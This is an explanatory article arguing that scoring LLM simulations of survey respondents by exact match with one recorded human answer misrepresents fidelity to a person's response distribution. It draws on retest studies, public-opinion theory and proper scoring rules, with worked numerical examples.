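# Why accuracy against a single recorded human answer misleads when evaluating LLM simulations of human behaviour

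## How simulated people are scored against recorded answers

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a survey question as if they were a particular person. Researchers describe the person to the model, ask it a question, and treat the output as an estimate of what that person would have said. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), who argue for the method in *Position*, call this LLM social simulation and define it as the use of language modelling to produce data that researchers can treat like behavioural data from human subjects. The data may be answers to an opinion poll, moves in an economic game or reactions in a psychology experiment.

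The attraction of simulations is mostly their cost and speed. A survey takes months and thousands of dollars, while a model returns survey-like answers in minutes. Anthis and colleagues thought simulations were already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false positive. Commercial users have gone further. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes product teams that query synthetic personas to decide which features to build, marketers who pre-test messages on them, and policy analysts who use them to gauge how a population might react. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups of simulated voters for political campaigns. The start-up Simile raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation to build AI "twins" that companies survey in place of ordinary market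 research (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*). The Pew Research Center, which runs large surveys of the American public, tested such twins and found that they estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*).

All of these users need a way to tell whether a simulated person resembles the real one. The usual way is to ask both the same question and see whether their answers agree.

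### The set-up

The researcher gives the model a persona, which is information about a real person, such as a few demographic facts or the transcript of a long interview. The model also receives a survey question with a fixed list of options and returns one of them. The researcher then compares that option with the recorded answer, which is the one response the person gave when they took the survey.

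Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) followed this procedure for 1,052 U.S. adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study they have since redone with a newer model. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours. The participants then filled in the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers built five personas for each participant: demographic facts, a short self-description, other survey answers, the interview transcript, and the survey answers and transcript together. They prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with a persona and up to four questions, and told it to imitate the person. Personas that included survey answers left out the questions being tested. The model scored a hit whenever it picked the same option as the participant.

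On 150 core questions the demographic persona scored 60.4%, the interview 69.4%, and the interview and survey answers together 72.8%. Random guessing would have scored 35%. (Three of the authors later co-founded Simile, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.)

Match accuracy is the share of questions on which the simulation's single answer equals the recorded answer. Anthis and colleagues call it exact matching and cite it as an example of the field's most common measures. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) calls it "hard similarity". Researchers use it where answers fall into categories. For the economic games, where participants chose amounts, Park and colleagues measured the average size of the error instead.

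A percentage like this is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the study by Park and colleagues, predicting the sample's most common answer for every participant scored 59.3%, so the demographic persona added about one point. Chen and colleagues faced the same problem, and one of the baselines they built was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and none of the four LLMs they tested did better.

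### An answer key for people

Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, trace the practice of scoring simulated people against recorded answers to coding and mathematics. Researchers in those fields collect one correct answer per problem, train the model to reproduce it, and check whether the output matches. This works because a sum has one right answer, so a model that matches more often is better at sums. Researchers who turned to simulating people kept the same method and treated a person's survey response as the correct answer.

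Researchers also had practical reasons to count matches with recorded answers. Most surveys ask each person each question once, so the data can serve as an answer key. The data are also plentiful. The pool from which Chen and colleagues drew their American test cases held 85,898 pairs of respondent and question. Counting matches requires only the model's answers, not access to its internals. A simulation that ignores the persona would need luck to outscore one that always gives the most common answer to each question, so a score well above that level means that the persona gives the model information about the person.

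People do not always answer the same question the same way, and Wang and colleagues argue that a recorded answer is therefore one draw from the range of answers the person might have given. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection beyond surveys in *HumanStudy-Bench*, a benchmark that reruns published experiments with models as the participants. They argue that current metrics often ignore the randomness in human responses.

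### A worked example

Wang and colleagues imagine a 26-year-old graduate student in a big city who is asked which factor matters most when choosing a job. In a simplified version with three of their options and invented probabilities, the student would answer salary with probability 0.5, stability with probability 0.3 and interest with probability 0.2 if asked repeatedly under comparable conditions. The survey records only one answer, which will probably be salary or stability but has a one in five chance of being interest.

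The three numbers, one for each option, are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, called the student's response distribution. The modal answer is the most probable one, here salary. A model also has a distribution over the options, and it is a faithful simulator of the student on this question if its probabilities equal the student's. A point-mass prediction puts all its probability on one answer, for instance 1 on salary and 0 on the other two.

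Total variation distance is a simple measure of how far a model's distribution of answers is from the human one. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each option. For the point-mass prediction of salary, this gives ½ × (|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.3| + |0 − 0.2|) = 0.5. The sum is halved because any excess probability on one option must be missing from the others, so the sum counts every discrepancy twice. The result is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no answer.

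| Prediction | Salary | Stability | Interest | Distance from the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful simulator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A model somewhat too sure of salary | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Point mass on salary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Point mass on stability | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |

For a point-mass prediction, the distance is 1 minus the probability that the person gives to the predicted answer. Wang and colleagues describe the aim of simulation in roughly this way: the model's distribution should be close to the person's, on average over people and questions. An ordinary survey does not let anyone check this, because it records only a single answer, such as "salary" or "stability", and not the person's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

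### Two versions of match accuracy

Match accuracy needs a single answer from the simulation, and there are two ways to get one from a model's distribution over answers. Papers often call the result "accuracy" either way, though the two methods can give different numbers for the same model.

The model in the table that is somewhat too sure of salary gives the three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A researcher can score it against the recorded answer in two ways. Top-option match accuracy compares the model's most probable option with the recorded answer. That option is salary, which the student says half the time, so the expected score is 0.5. Sampled match accuracy instead compares the recorded answer with one answer drawn according to the model's probabilities. A hit now requires the student's draw and the model's draw to agree, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3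 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.41. The expected score is nine percentage points lower for the same model and student.

Wang and colleagues define accuracy using the model's top option. They compute the model's probability of generating each option, rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and take the option with the largest. Chen and colleagues report both single-answer and top-option accuracy in one column of results. With one prompt they asked a model for a single answer and scored that. With another they asked it for a probability for every option and scored the most probable one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.563 on the General Social Survey with the single answer and 0.589 with the top option. On the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data, the scores were 0.236 and 0.277. Top-option scores were expected to be higher, but the prompts differed as well as the scoring, so we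 can't tell how much of the gap comes from sampling. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly higher on the General Social Survey with the single answer (0.587) than with the top option (0.583).

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a fixed-option answer from a model, to see how much the choice of method matters. The comparison covered ten models, four political surveys from the United States and Germany, and 32 million simulated responses. The researchers scored the single answer a method gave, or the most probable option if it gave a probability for each. Their main measure was an average F1 score, which is related to accuracy but weights every option equally, however rare. On the two German election surveys, set-ups that all beat a random reshuffling of the human answers still differed from one another by more than 0.35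 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahnert and colleagues conclude that the field has no standard method yet, which makes it risky to compare accuracy figures from different papers.

Ahnert and colleagues also varied the decoding rule, which turns the model's probabilities into text. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the answer is a single token, greedy decoding returns the most probable option, so the two versions of match accuracy are the same. If the model writes out some reasoning first, they can differ, because greedy decoding follows only one line of reasoning, and other lines that are together more probable may lead to a different option. Ahnert and colleagues found no clear pattern by decoding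 rule, and how they asked for the answer mattered far more.

A model's most probable option can depend on how it is measured. A popular shortcut is to read the probabilities of the options at the first token of the reply. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that, in models trained to follow instructions, these probabilities often disagree with the answer the model then writes. One reason, which Ahnert and colleagues mention, is that the reply may open with a phrase such as "My answer is", so the first token is not an option. Two researchers may therefore score different answers from the same model if one uses the first-token favourite and the other uses the written answer.

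The choice between sampled and top-option match accuracy matters more when the model's own distribution is more spread out. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) cites work in which random sampling and small prompt changes together made accuracy for individual respondents unstable. By contrast, when Park and colleagues reran their interview-based simulations, the answers were nearly identical. Such a model's predictions are close to point masses, so a single draw is almost always its top option and the two scores are nearly equal.

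### The precedent of annotator disagreement

Researchers who prepare text for machine learning encountered the single-answer problem earlier. They might ask several annotators whether a comment is offensive, then reduce the votes to one "gold" label that later models have to reproduce. Aroyo and Welty (2015), Uma and colleagues (2021) and Plank (2022) all questioned this practice. As Wang and colleagues summarise that work, disagreement among annotators carries signal. Models should therefore learn from soft labels, which give each possible label a probability, and evaluators should score them against the spread of labels that annotators chose.

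The argument applies only partly to simulated people, because the variation of interest is within one person's answers. When ten annotators disagree about one comment, their votes directly estimate the distribution the evaluator wants. Estimating the graduate student's distribution requires asking the same student again. Asking ten other graduate students the job question would instead show how graduate students differ from one another, and a group can split 50–30–20 even if each member would give the same answer every time.

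An annotator can misread a comment and label it wrongly, but a student who sincerely answers "interest" on the day of the survey is describing their own priorities, so there is no misreading to correct. A simulation that answers "interest" one time in five represents that student correctly.

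## What it means to say a person has a response distribution

The graduate student's response distribution of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 describes how the student would answer in an imaginary experiment where a researcher repeatedly asks the job question and the student never remembers an earlier answer. For person i, pᵢ(k) is the probability of giving answer k on any one occasion.

Wang and colleagues define their target in nearly the same way, but they attach it to a "context", made up of a persona and a situation, rather than to a particular person. A persona such as "26-year-old graduate student in a big city" fits thousands of people, so repeating the context need not mean asking the same student again. Wang and colleagues appeal to two kinds of variation, either of which can occur without the other: one person may act differently on comparable occasions, and people with similar profiles may choose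 differently.

### One person, one persona, one population

Three distributions are easy to confuse. A response distribution covers one person's answers over repeated occasions. A persona distribution is the average of the response distributions of everyone who fits a persona, and the population distribution is the average over everyone in the population. Because averaging hides individual differences, two populations can have identical distributions even when their members have quite different response distributions.

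Suppose Ana always answers A and Ben always answers B, while Cleo and Dan each toss a coin.

| | Chance of A, one member | Chance of A, the other member | Expected share of A in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cleo and Dan | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A pollster who asks a random sample once can't distinguish a large town of Anas and Bens in equal numbers from one where everyone is like Cleo and Dan. About half the sample will say A in both towns, however many people the pollster asks. Asking the same people twice would distinguish the towns, because everyone in the first would repeat their answer, while only about half the people in the second would.

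The difference can be written as a sum. Score A as 1 and B as 0, and let pᵢ be person i's chance of saying A. The variance of the answers in a town is then

average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ.

The first term is variation within people and the second is variation between them. Both towns have a total variance of 0.25, but it is all between people in the Anas' and Bens' town and all within people in the coin-tossers' town. A model that gives A and B equal probability for everybody would reproduce both polls. It would simulate Cleo and Dan faithfully, but its total variation distance from Ana's response distribution, and from Ben's, would be 0.5.

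Real groups fall somewhere between the two towns. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) tested how well the attributes in each respondent's persona predicted that person's answers to 15 attitude questions, using 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries. The persona accounted for 19.2% of the variance in the answers. The other 81% combines lasting differences between people who share a persona with each person's variation from one occasion to the next, and a single round of interviews can't separate the two. Suchecki and Florès therefore reran their analysis with the reliability of human answers set at values from 1 (perfectly reliable) down to 0.5. If reliability were 0.8, 20% of the variance would come from variation within people and about 61% from lasting differences that the persona misses. At 0.5, those shares would be 50% and 31%.

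Researchers' vocabulary can hide the distinction. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) measured human "response consistency" in two experiments on made-up Italian words. In each, 60 people chose which of two options was closer in meaning to a target. The measure is the entropy of the split among the 60 participants, so it captures how far they agreed with one another. It averaged about 0.87 on a scale where 1 means an even split. An even split could arise because everyone was guessing, or because half the participants firmly favoured one option and half the other.

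### Why one person's answers vary

Wang and colleagues rest their claim that people answer probabilistically on several older theories. One, random utility theory, comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the economist Daniel McFadden. Luce's rule gives each option a strength and sets its probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. In McFadden's version, an option's utility is a steady part V plus a random part, and the person picks whichever option has the highest sum at that moment. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the probability of option k works out as

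P(k) = exp(Vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ),

which is Luce's rule with exp(V) as the strength. The graduate student's probabilities correspond to steady utilities of 0 for salary, −0.51 for stability and −0.92 for interest. Salary is always the best option on its steady part, but the random parts push another option above it half the time.

The formula does not specify where the random part comes from. It could be real fluctuation in what the student wants, or it could stand for unmeasured influences that fully determine the choice.

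Political scientists found the same problem in survey data. In 1964 Philip Converse analysed a panel study that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side twice, compared with the ten expected by chance. People's first answers predicted their third answers about as well as their second answers did, which would be odd if opinions were gradually drifting. Converse concluded that part of the public held perfectly stable opinions, while most of the rest had no real opinion and answered as if flipping a coin. One question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, fitted this model almost perfectly. People who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers about it.

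*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* re-examined the same panel and rejected the conclusion that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans had true attitudes, arguing in part that a real attitude can produce different answers at different times. Two hypothetical groups of a hundred people, each asked three times to choose between A and B, support this objection. In the first group, 30 people always say A, 30 always say B and 40 toss a coin each time. In the second, half the people say A with probability 0.89 and the other half say B with probability 0.89. In both groups, about 35 people answer A every time, about 35 answer B every time, and about 5 give each of the six mixed sequences, such as A, A, B. Three interviews therefore cannot distinguish a public split between people with firm opinions and people with none from a public in which everybody leans one way and occasionally gives the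 other answer. The two groups' results would begin to differ with a fourth interview.

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) explains how people might lean towards an answer without always giving it. Zaller and Feldman assumed that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues, rather than opinions as specific as a typical survey question, and that they answer from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads when asked. Suchecki and Florès describe the model as an average over considerations that the person samples at that moment. If 60% of the considerations in someone's head favour a policy and only one comes to mind, the person supports it 60% of the time. If five come to mind and the majority decides, support rises to 68%. The person's views are the same in both cases, but the answer is steadier when more considerations come to mind.

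If unstable answers come from people with no opinion, as Converse argued, a model should give those people even odds, and knowing more about them won't help. If the answers come from people with a mixture of considerations, as Zaller and Feldman argued, the odds depend on the mixture, which a long interview might reveal. The second account is more hopeful for builders of simulated people, but it doesn't cover every kind of opinion. Zaller later acknowledged that the fuller model in his book leaves out less conventional attitudes, including some that citizens may be unable to put into words in a survey.

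Two psychologists extend the idea beyond politics. Paul Slovic argues that people often construct a preference while answering, so the way a researcher asks helps to shape it. For example, a person may choose a safe bet over a risky one but then name a higher selling price for the risky one. On this view, a person's response distribution is specific to the form of the question, and rewording the question may change it. William Fleeson describes a personality trait as a distribution of momentary states. Extraverts are sometimes quiet, but they differ from introverts in how often they are talkative, and observing someone at one party gives little evidence of that frequency.

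### Four reasons for a different answer

Suppose the graduate student says "salary" in May and "stability" in June. At least four things could have happened.

The student may be wavering. Both considerations influence the student and neither has changed, but in June the student thought of the other one. Wavering like this is the central case of a response distribution.

In a slip, unlike wavering, the student meant salary but clicked the wrong line or misread the question. Whether slips belong in the distribution depends on the simulation's purpose. A simulation meant to predict survey data should reproduce them, since the data will contain them, but one meant to represent the student's priorities should not. In classical test theory, which Suchecki and Florès summarise, an observed score is a true score plus error (X = T + E). This works well for slips but less well for wavering, where there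 may be no single true answer.

The student may also have changed their mind. If a sick parent has made a secure income permanently more important to them, the June answer is a draw from a new distribution, and an average of the May and June answers would not describe the student in either month.

Finally, the circumstances may have differed in a way nobody recorded. Perhaps the student's supervisor had lost a grant that morning. The student's outlook will return to normal next week, and anyone who knew about the grant could have predicted the answer.

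### A retest after two weeks

Park and colleagues collected the most useful data for this question because their participants completed everything except the interview twice. A survey firm recruited adults from an online panel, using quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. In June and early July 2024, the AI interviewer asked each participant 99 scripted questions about their life and views, and added about 82 follow-ups of its own. The participants' side of the transcript averaged 6,491 words. Participants then answered 177 multiple-choice questions and six numerical ones from the General Social Survey, and rated themselves on the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality test.

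Participants then made five choices in economic games, with real bonuses at stake. They divided $5 between themselves and a stranger, decided how much of $3 to entrust to another player, and decided how much to send back when someone trusted them. They also chose how much of $4 to put into a common pot, and whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma. They finished the session with five short psychology experiments. About two weeks later, they repeated the surveys, games and experiments. Of the 1,458 people who finished the first wave by the recruitment firm's count, 1,052 finished the second. The study analyses only those 1,052, who may well answer more consistently than the people who didn't return.

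For 200 of the participants, the researchers also ran the simulations twice, which allows a comparison between people and model on the same questions.

| | People: same answer two weeks later | Interview-based simulation: same answer when run again |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (150 questions) | 80% | 96% |
| Big Five (44 statements) | 58% | 92% |
| Economic games (5 choices) | 53% | 89% |

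So people changed about one survey answer in five, and nearly half of their choices in the games. (Across all 1,052 participants the figure for the General Social Survey was 79.5%.)

The three human figures aren't directly comparable, because people are more likely to repeat an answer by chance when there are few options. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For the full sample, kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.63 across four groups of General Social Survey questions and was 0.41 for the Big Five statements. The personality answers were less stable than the survey answers even after allowing for chance.

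The 58% figure also understates their stability, because it counts a move from 4 to 5 on a five-point scale as a changed answer, just like a move from 1 to 5. When Park and colleagues averaged the statements into scores for the five traits, the scores correlated at 0.88 across the two waves. This fits Fleeson's account, in which single responses vary around a fairly steady centre. Choices within each game were less stable, correlating at only 0.44 on average, so a person who was generous the first time was only moderately likely to be among the generous ones two weeks later. However, playing a game for the second time is not quite the same situation, since the player has had time to think about it.

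Different response distributions can produce the same agreement rate. On a two-option question, both of the hundred-person groups above would produce 80% agreement. That rate is strong evidence that many answers are not fixed, but it gives little evidence about how the variation is spread over people and questions.

### How much of the change is a change of mind?

Three interviews, spaced out in time, can separate real change from unreliable answers if reliability stays the same throughout. Unreliable answers weaken the correlation between any two interviews by the same amount, however far apart they are. Drifting opinions weaken the correlation between the first and third interviews most, because more time has passed. A standard estimate of reliability uses this fact:

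reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃,

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. If neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.6 and the first and third at 0.5, reliability is 0.72 and some opinions have moved. If all three correlations are 0.6, reliability is 0.6 and the formula attributes none of the instability to lasting change. Converse's respondents looked much like the second case.

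Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest with published reliability estimates for 131 of the same questions. Those estimates came from panels that the General Social Survey interviewed three times at two-year intervals. The two-week correlations averaged 0.81 and the published reliabilities averaged 0.73, with the two-week correlation higher for 108 of the questions. A two-week correlation should equal reliability multiplied by the stability of opinions over those two weeks, so real changes of opinion would push it below reliability. Since it was mostly above, few participants can have changed their minds. The researchers suggest that the correlations were higher because some participants remembered their first answers, or because filling in the forms alone online made people more consistent.

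Memory complicates the common reading of human retest agreement as a lower bound on reliability. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reads it this way when comparing simulated people with human retests, because true changes of opinion lower the agreement. This is sensible for the two-year General Social Survey panel it uses, where people have had plenty of time to change their minds and forget their answers. Another of its surveys has a retest interval of only ten days, over which memory may raise agreement by more than changes of mind lower it. The figure would then no longer be a lower bound.

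Slips are harder to count, but the questions about facts and behaviour offer a clue. Participants gave the same answer to those only 85% of the time. Most such facts cannot have changed in two weeks, so mistakes, poor memory and unclear options must explain much of the remaining 15%. If slips are about as common on opinion questions, they also explain a good part of the disagreement there, and wavering explains less of it than the raw figures suggest. A two-wave design cannot separate wavering from the effects of unrecorded circumstances, because the researchers don't know what kind of day each participant was having.

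### Would a complete description fix the answer?

A sceptic can object that the student never really had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On any given day, the student's mood, the news and the first thought that came to mind led to one answer. Someone who knew all of these could have predicted "interest" with certainty. If so, the distribution describes the researcher's ignorance, and the recorded answer was the right one.

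Suppose the sceptic is right, and the student says salary whenever money is tight (50% of days), stability after bad news from the department (30%), and interest after a good day in the lab (20%). A simulator given a description of the day should put all its probability on one answer, but a simulator given only a description of the student should assign 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because that is how often the student gives each answer. Similarly, the atmosphere may follow fixed laws, but a forecaster with limited measurements is still right to say that there is a 30% chance of rain.

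The distribution therefore depends on what information the simulator has. This answers the objection without settling whether people are deterministic. It also suits how simulation is done, since a persona describes a person but almost never the moment when they answered. But accepting this reply means conceding more than it may seem.

The best prediction of a person's answer to a question depends on the information the model has about that person. Suppose Ana always answers A and Ben always answers B. If a persona fits both of them, a model that has only the persona can do no better than to give A and B equal odds. That prediction is as good as the model's information allows, but it describes Ana poorly. The word "faithful" is therefore ambiguous without a fixed standard. Here the standard is the person's own response distribution, which holds everything lasting about the person fixed and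 lets only the occasion vary. A model with a thin persona can fall short of this standard even if it uses the persona correctly.

The phrase "comparable conditions" also involves a choice about how narrowly to define the conditions. If they include everything down to the student's last thought before answering, then on the sceptic's view only one answer is possible. If they include any day in the next ten years, the distribution also reflects changes of mind. Neither extreme is useful for simulating a survey, but the theories above don't determine which point between them to use. Park and colleagues in effect chose the same online form about two weeks later, in whatever mood the participant was in. A different interval or a telephone interviewer would have defined a somewhat different distribution.

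Some of the apparent randomness is also predictable. A model given information about the lost grant might predict the student's June answer better than the student's own answer from May does. A person's agreement with themselves after two weeks is therefore not necessarily the best score a simulation could reach, though it is sometimes treated as that limit, and some researchers divide accuracy by it.

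## Why matching one recorded answer does not measure fidelity

If one model scores better than another at simulating a person, it should also be closer to that person's response distribution. Wang and colleagues argue that match accuracy does not meet this requirement. They reason that a simulation should reproduce the person's whole response distribution, and that the recorded answer is one draw from it. Match accuracy, as they define it, compares that draw with the model's most probable option and ignores the model's other probabilities. If these premises are true, a model can score higher without being more faithful.

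The first premise is a choice of purpose, and some users of simulations would reasonably reject it. The retest data in the previous section support the second premise for many survey questions. The third premise describes top-option match accuracy. Sampled match accuracy needs a separate analysis because it has a different defect.

### Three ways a comparison can go wrong

Wang and colleagues compare two models on a single question and distinguish three cases. The example of the graduate student who answers salary, stability and interest with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 illustrates all three. The table shows whether each model's top option matches the recorded answer.

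| Recorded answer | Chance | Faithful simulator | Point mass on salary | Point mass on stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.5 | hit | hit | miss |
| Stability | 0.3 | miss | miss | hit |
| Interest | 0.2 | miss | miss | miss |
| *Distance from the student* | | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

In the first case, the faithful simulator and the point mass on salary both predict salary, their top option, so they get the same score whatever the student answered, even though the simulator is perfect and the point mass is at a distance of 0.5 from the student. If p_max is the probability of a person's modal answer, a point mass on that answer is at a distance of 1 − p_max from the person. For someone equally likely to choose any of ten options, that distance is 0.9, and match accuracy still can't distinguish the two models.

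In the second case, the two models' top options differ and neither matches the recorded answer. Whenever the student says interest, the faithful simulator and the point mass on stability both score zero, although the point mass is 0.7 away from the student.

In the third case, exactly one model scores a hit, so match accuracy ranks it higher. This ranking is correct when the student says salary, because the faithful simulator beats the model that always predicts stability, but it is backward when the student says stability. A model that always predicts interest is even further from the student, at a distance of 0.8, yet it beats the faithful simulator one time in five. The rarer an answer is, the further a model that always predicts it is from the student, but match accuracy still credits that model with a hit whenever the answer is recorded.

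These examples show that match accuracy can fail on a single question. But researchers rank models on many questions, and Wang and colleagues define accuracy as an average over them. How much their argument matters therefore depends on which failures remain after averaging.

### The expected scores

Over many questions, a model's match accuracy approaches its expected score. In the top-option version, this score is the probability that the person gives the model's top option, so it can be at most p_max, which is 0.5 for the student.

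The sampled version needs the model's draw and the person's draw to agree. If the model gives option k with probability qₖ and the person gives it with probability pₖ, then

expected sampled match = Σₖ qₖ pₖ.

A faithful simulator has q = p, so its expected score is Σₖ pₖ². For the student, this is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A model that always answers "salary" scores 0.5, which is 12 percentage points higher than the faithful simulator.

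A faithful simulator's expected accuracy is never higher than that of a point mass on the person's modal answer. It equals the sum of the squares of the person's answer probabilities, which is an average of those probabilities weighted by themselves, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The two scores are equal only if the person is equally likely to give every answer they ever give, as when they never change their answer or are equally likely to give either of two answers. With two options, the faithful simulator loses most on someone who gives the modal answer 75% of the time, where it scores 0.625 and the point mass scores 0.75.

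Under this formula, a developer can also raise a model's expected score by making it overconfident. Moving 0.1 of probability from interest to salary adds 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.03, which is why the model that puts somewhat too much probability on salary scores 0.41. Each further shift towards salary raises the score, until salary has all the probability.

| Probabilities for salary, stability, interest | Distance from the student | Expected top-option match | Expected sampled match |
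|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (faithful) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.39, 0.41, 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The fourth model never answers stability, which the student chooses three times in ten, yet it ties with the faithful simulator on both scores.

Psychologists have long used the same arithmetic to study how people guess. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building digital twins of about 2,000 people, includes one such problem. Someone shuffles a deck of seven cards marked 1 and three marked 2 ten times, and each time the participant predicts the number on the top card, for an imaginary $100 per correct prediction. Always predicting 1 earns $700 on average. Predicting 1 seven times and 2 three times, which psychologists call probability matching,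 earns $580 on average. *Twin-2K-500* classifies the first strategy as normatively correct.

A gambler earns the most by always choosing the most frequent option, but *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (2025) points out that researchers learn less from participants who do this. They can tell that the participants have identified that option, but not what they know about the others. Participants who match probabilities earn less but show that they have learned the whole distribution. Similarly, a faithful simulator of the graduate student has to vary its answers, even though it will then match the recorded answer less often.

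Statisticians who study forecasts had already described both versions of match accuracy under other names. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, examine a rule that penalises a forecaster of a yes-or-no event by 1 minus the probability given to the actual outcome. This is the expected sampled score turned into a penalty. They show that a forecaster who believes rain has a 70% chance does best by announcing 100%. Statisticians call such a rule improper because an honest forecast can have a worse expected score than a dishonest one.

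Brehmer and Gneiting then repair the rule by replacing every forecast with the all-or-nothing forecast that would do best if the original were true, so the 70% forecast is scored as 100%. The repaired rule is misclassification error, the yes-or-no equivalent of top-option match accuracy. They insist, contrary to claims on blogs, that this rule is proper, meaning that no other forecast has a better expected score than the honest one. But it isn't strictly proper, since dishonest forecasts can tie with the honest one.

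Suppose a developer comparing simulations has a model that answers in a single token and has exactly the student's probabilities. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding would raise its match accuracy from 38% to 50%. The change would add no information about the student, and it would make the model's answers much less like the student's.

### What averaging removes

In a hypothetical survey, the student chooses among three options on each question with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One model reproduces these probabilities faithfully, and the other always predicts the second most likely option. If each model is scored on whether its top option matches the student's answer, the worse model beats the faithful one 30% of the time on one question, about 18% of the time over ten questions, and about 1% of the time over a hundred. These figures assume that the student's answers to different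 questions are independent.

The top-option version gives a perfect model a stronger guarantee, that no rival can have a higher expected score. On every question, the perfect model's top option is the person's modal answer, which has the highest possible expected score, p_max, so the guarantee also holds for any average over questions and people. A rival can still beat the perfect model by luck, but this risk is real with twenty questions and small with thousands. This considerably weakens the third case in the argument by Wang and colleagues, in which a worse model scores higher than a perfect one.

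Averaging does not protect the perfect model in this way if the researcher scores sampled answers. With more questions, it becomes more certain that the perfect model will score lower than the point mass on salary.

Top-option accuracy is the right measure when the user needs only a good single guess. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that misclassification error matches the losses of someone who must act on a yes-or-no forecast and for whom a false alarm is as bad as a missed event. A company that wants to show each customer the one product they are most likely to choose is in a similar position, because it may not matter to the company how likely the customer was to choose something else. Such a company rejects the first premise of Wang and colleagues. A pollster or social scientist usually can't, because a simulated population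 in which everyone gives their most likely answer misstates how many people hold each opinion. If a thousand people all had the student's probabilities, the simulation would show unanimous support for salary.

### What averaging leaves

Even for top-option scores, the guarantee applies only to a perfect model, and it rules out losing but not tying. The faithful simulator and the model that puts all its probability on salary both have an expected score of 0.5 per question, whether the test has one question or a million.

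Two forecasting systems can have almost the same misclassification error even when only one of them has ruled out something that then happened. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare systems that predicted, a day ahead, whether the sun would produce a flare of at least a certain strength. The misclassification error, which is the share of forecasts on the wrong side of 50%, was 27.3% for the Korean Space Weather Agency's system and 27.5% for one from Trinity College Dublin. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster more heavily the less probability they gave to what happened. On this score the Korean system's average penalty was infinite, so it must at least once have given zero probability to an outcome that then occurred. The Dublin system never did this, since its average penalty was finite. Misclassification error does not reflect the difference because it treats forecasts of 51% and 100%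 as the same prediction.

The problem is worse for imperfect models, which include every actual simulation, because match accuracy can rank a less faithful model above a more faithful one. Suppose a person chooses A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49. One model gives A a probability of 0.49 and B a probability of 0.51. Each probability is off by only 0.02, but the model's top option is B, so its expected match accuracy is 49%. Another model always predicts A. Its probabilities are each off by 0.49, yet its expected match accuracy is 51%.

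Collecting more answers makes this mistake worse. If a test consists of questions like this one, the less faithful model scores higher about 54% of the time after a hundred answers and about 98% of the time after ten thousand. A researcher with a large sample would report a statistically significant difference in favour of the less faithful model.

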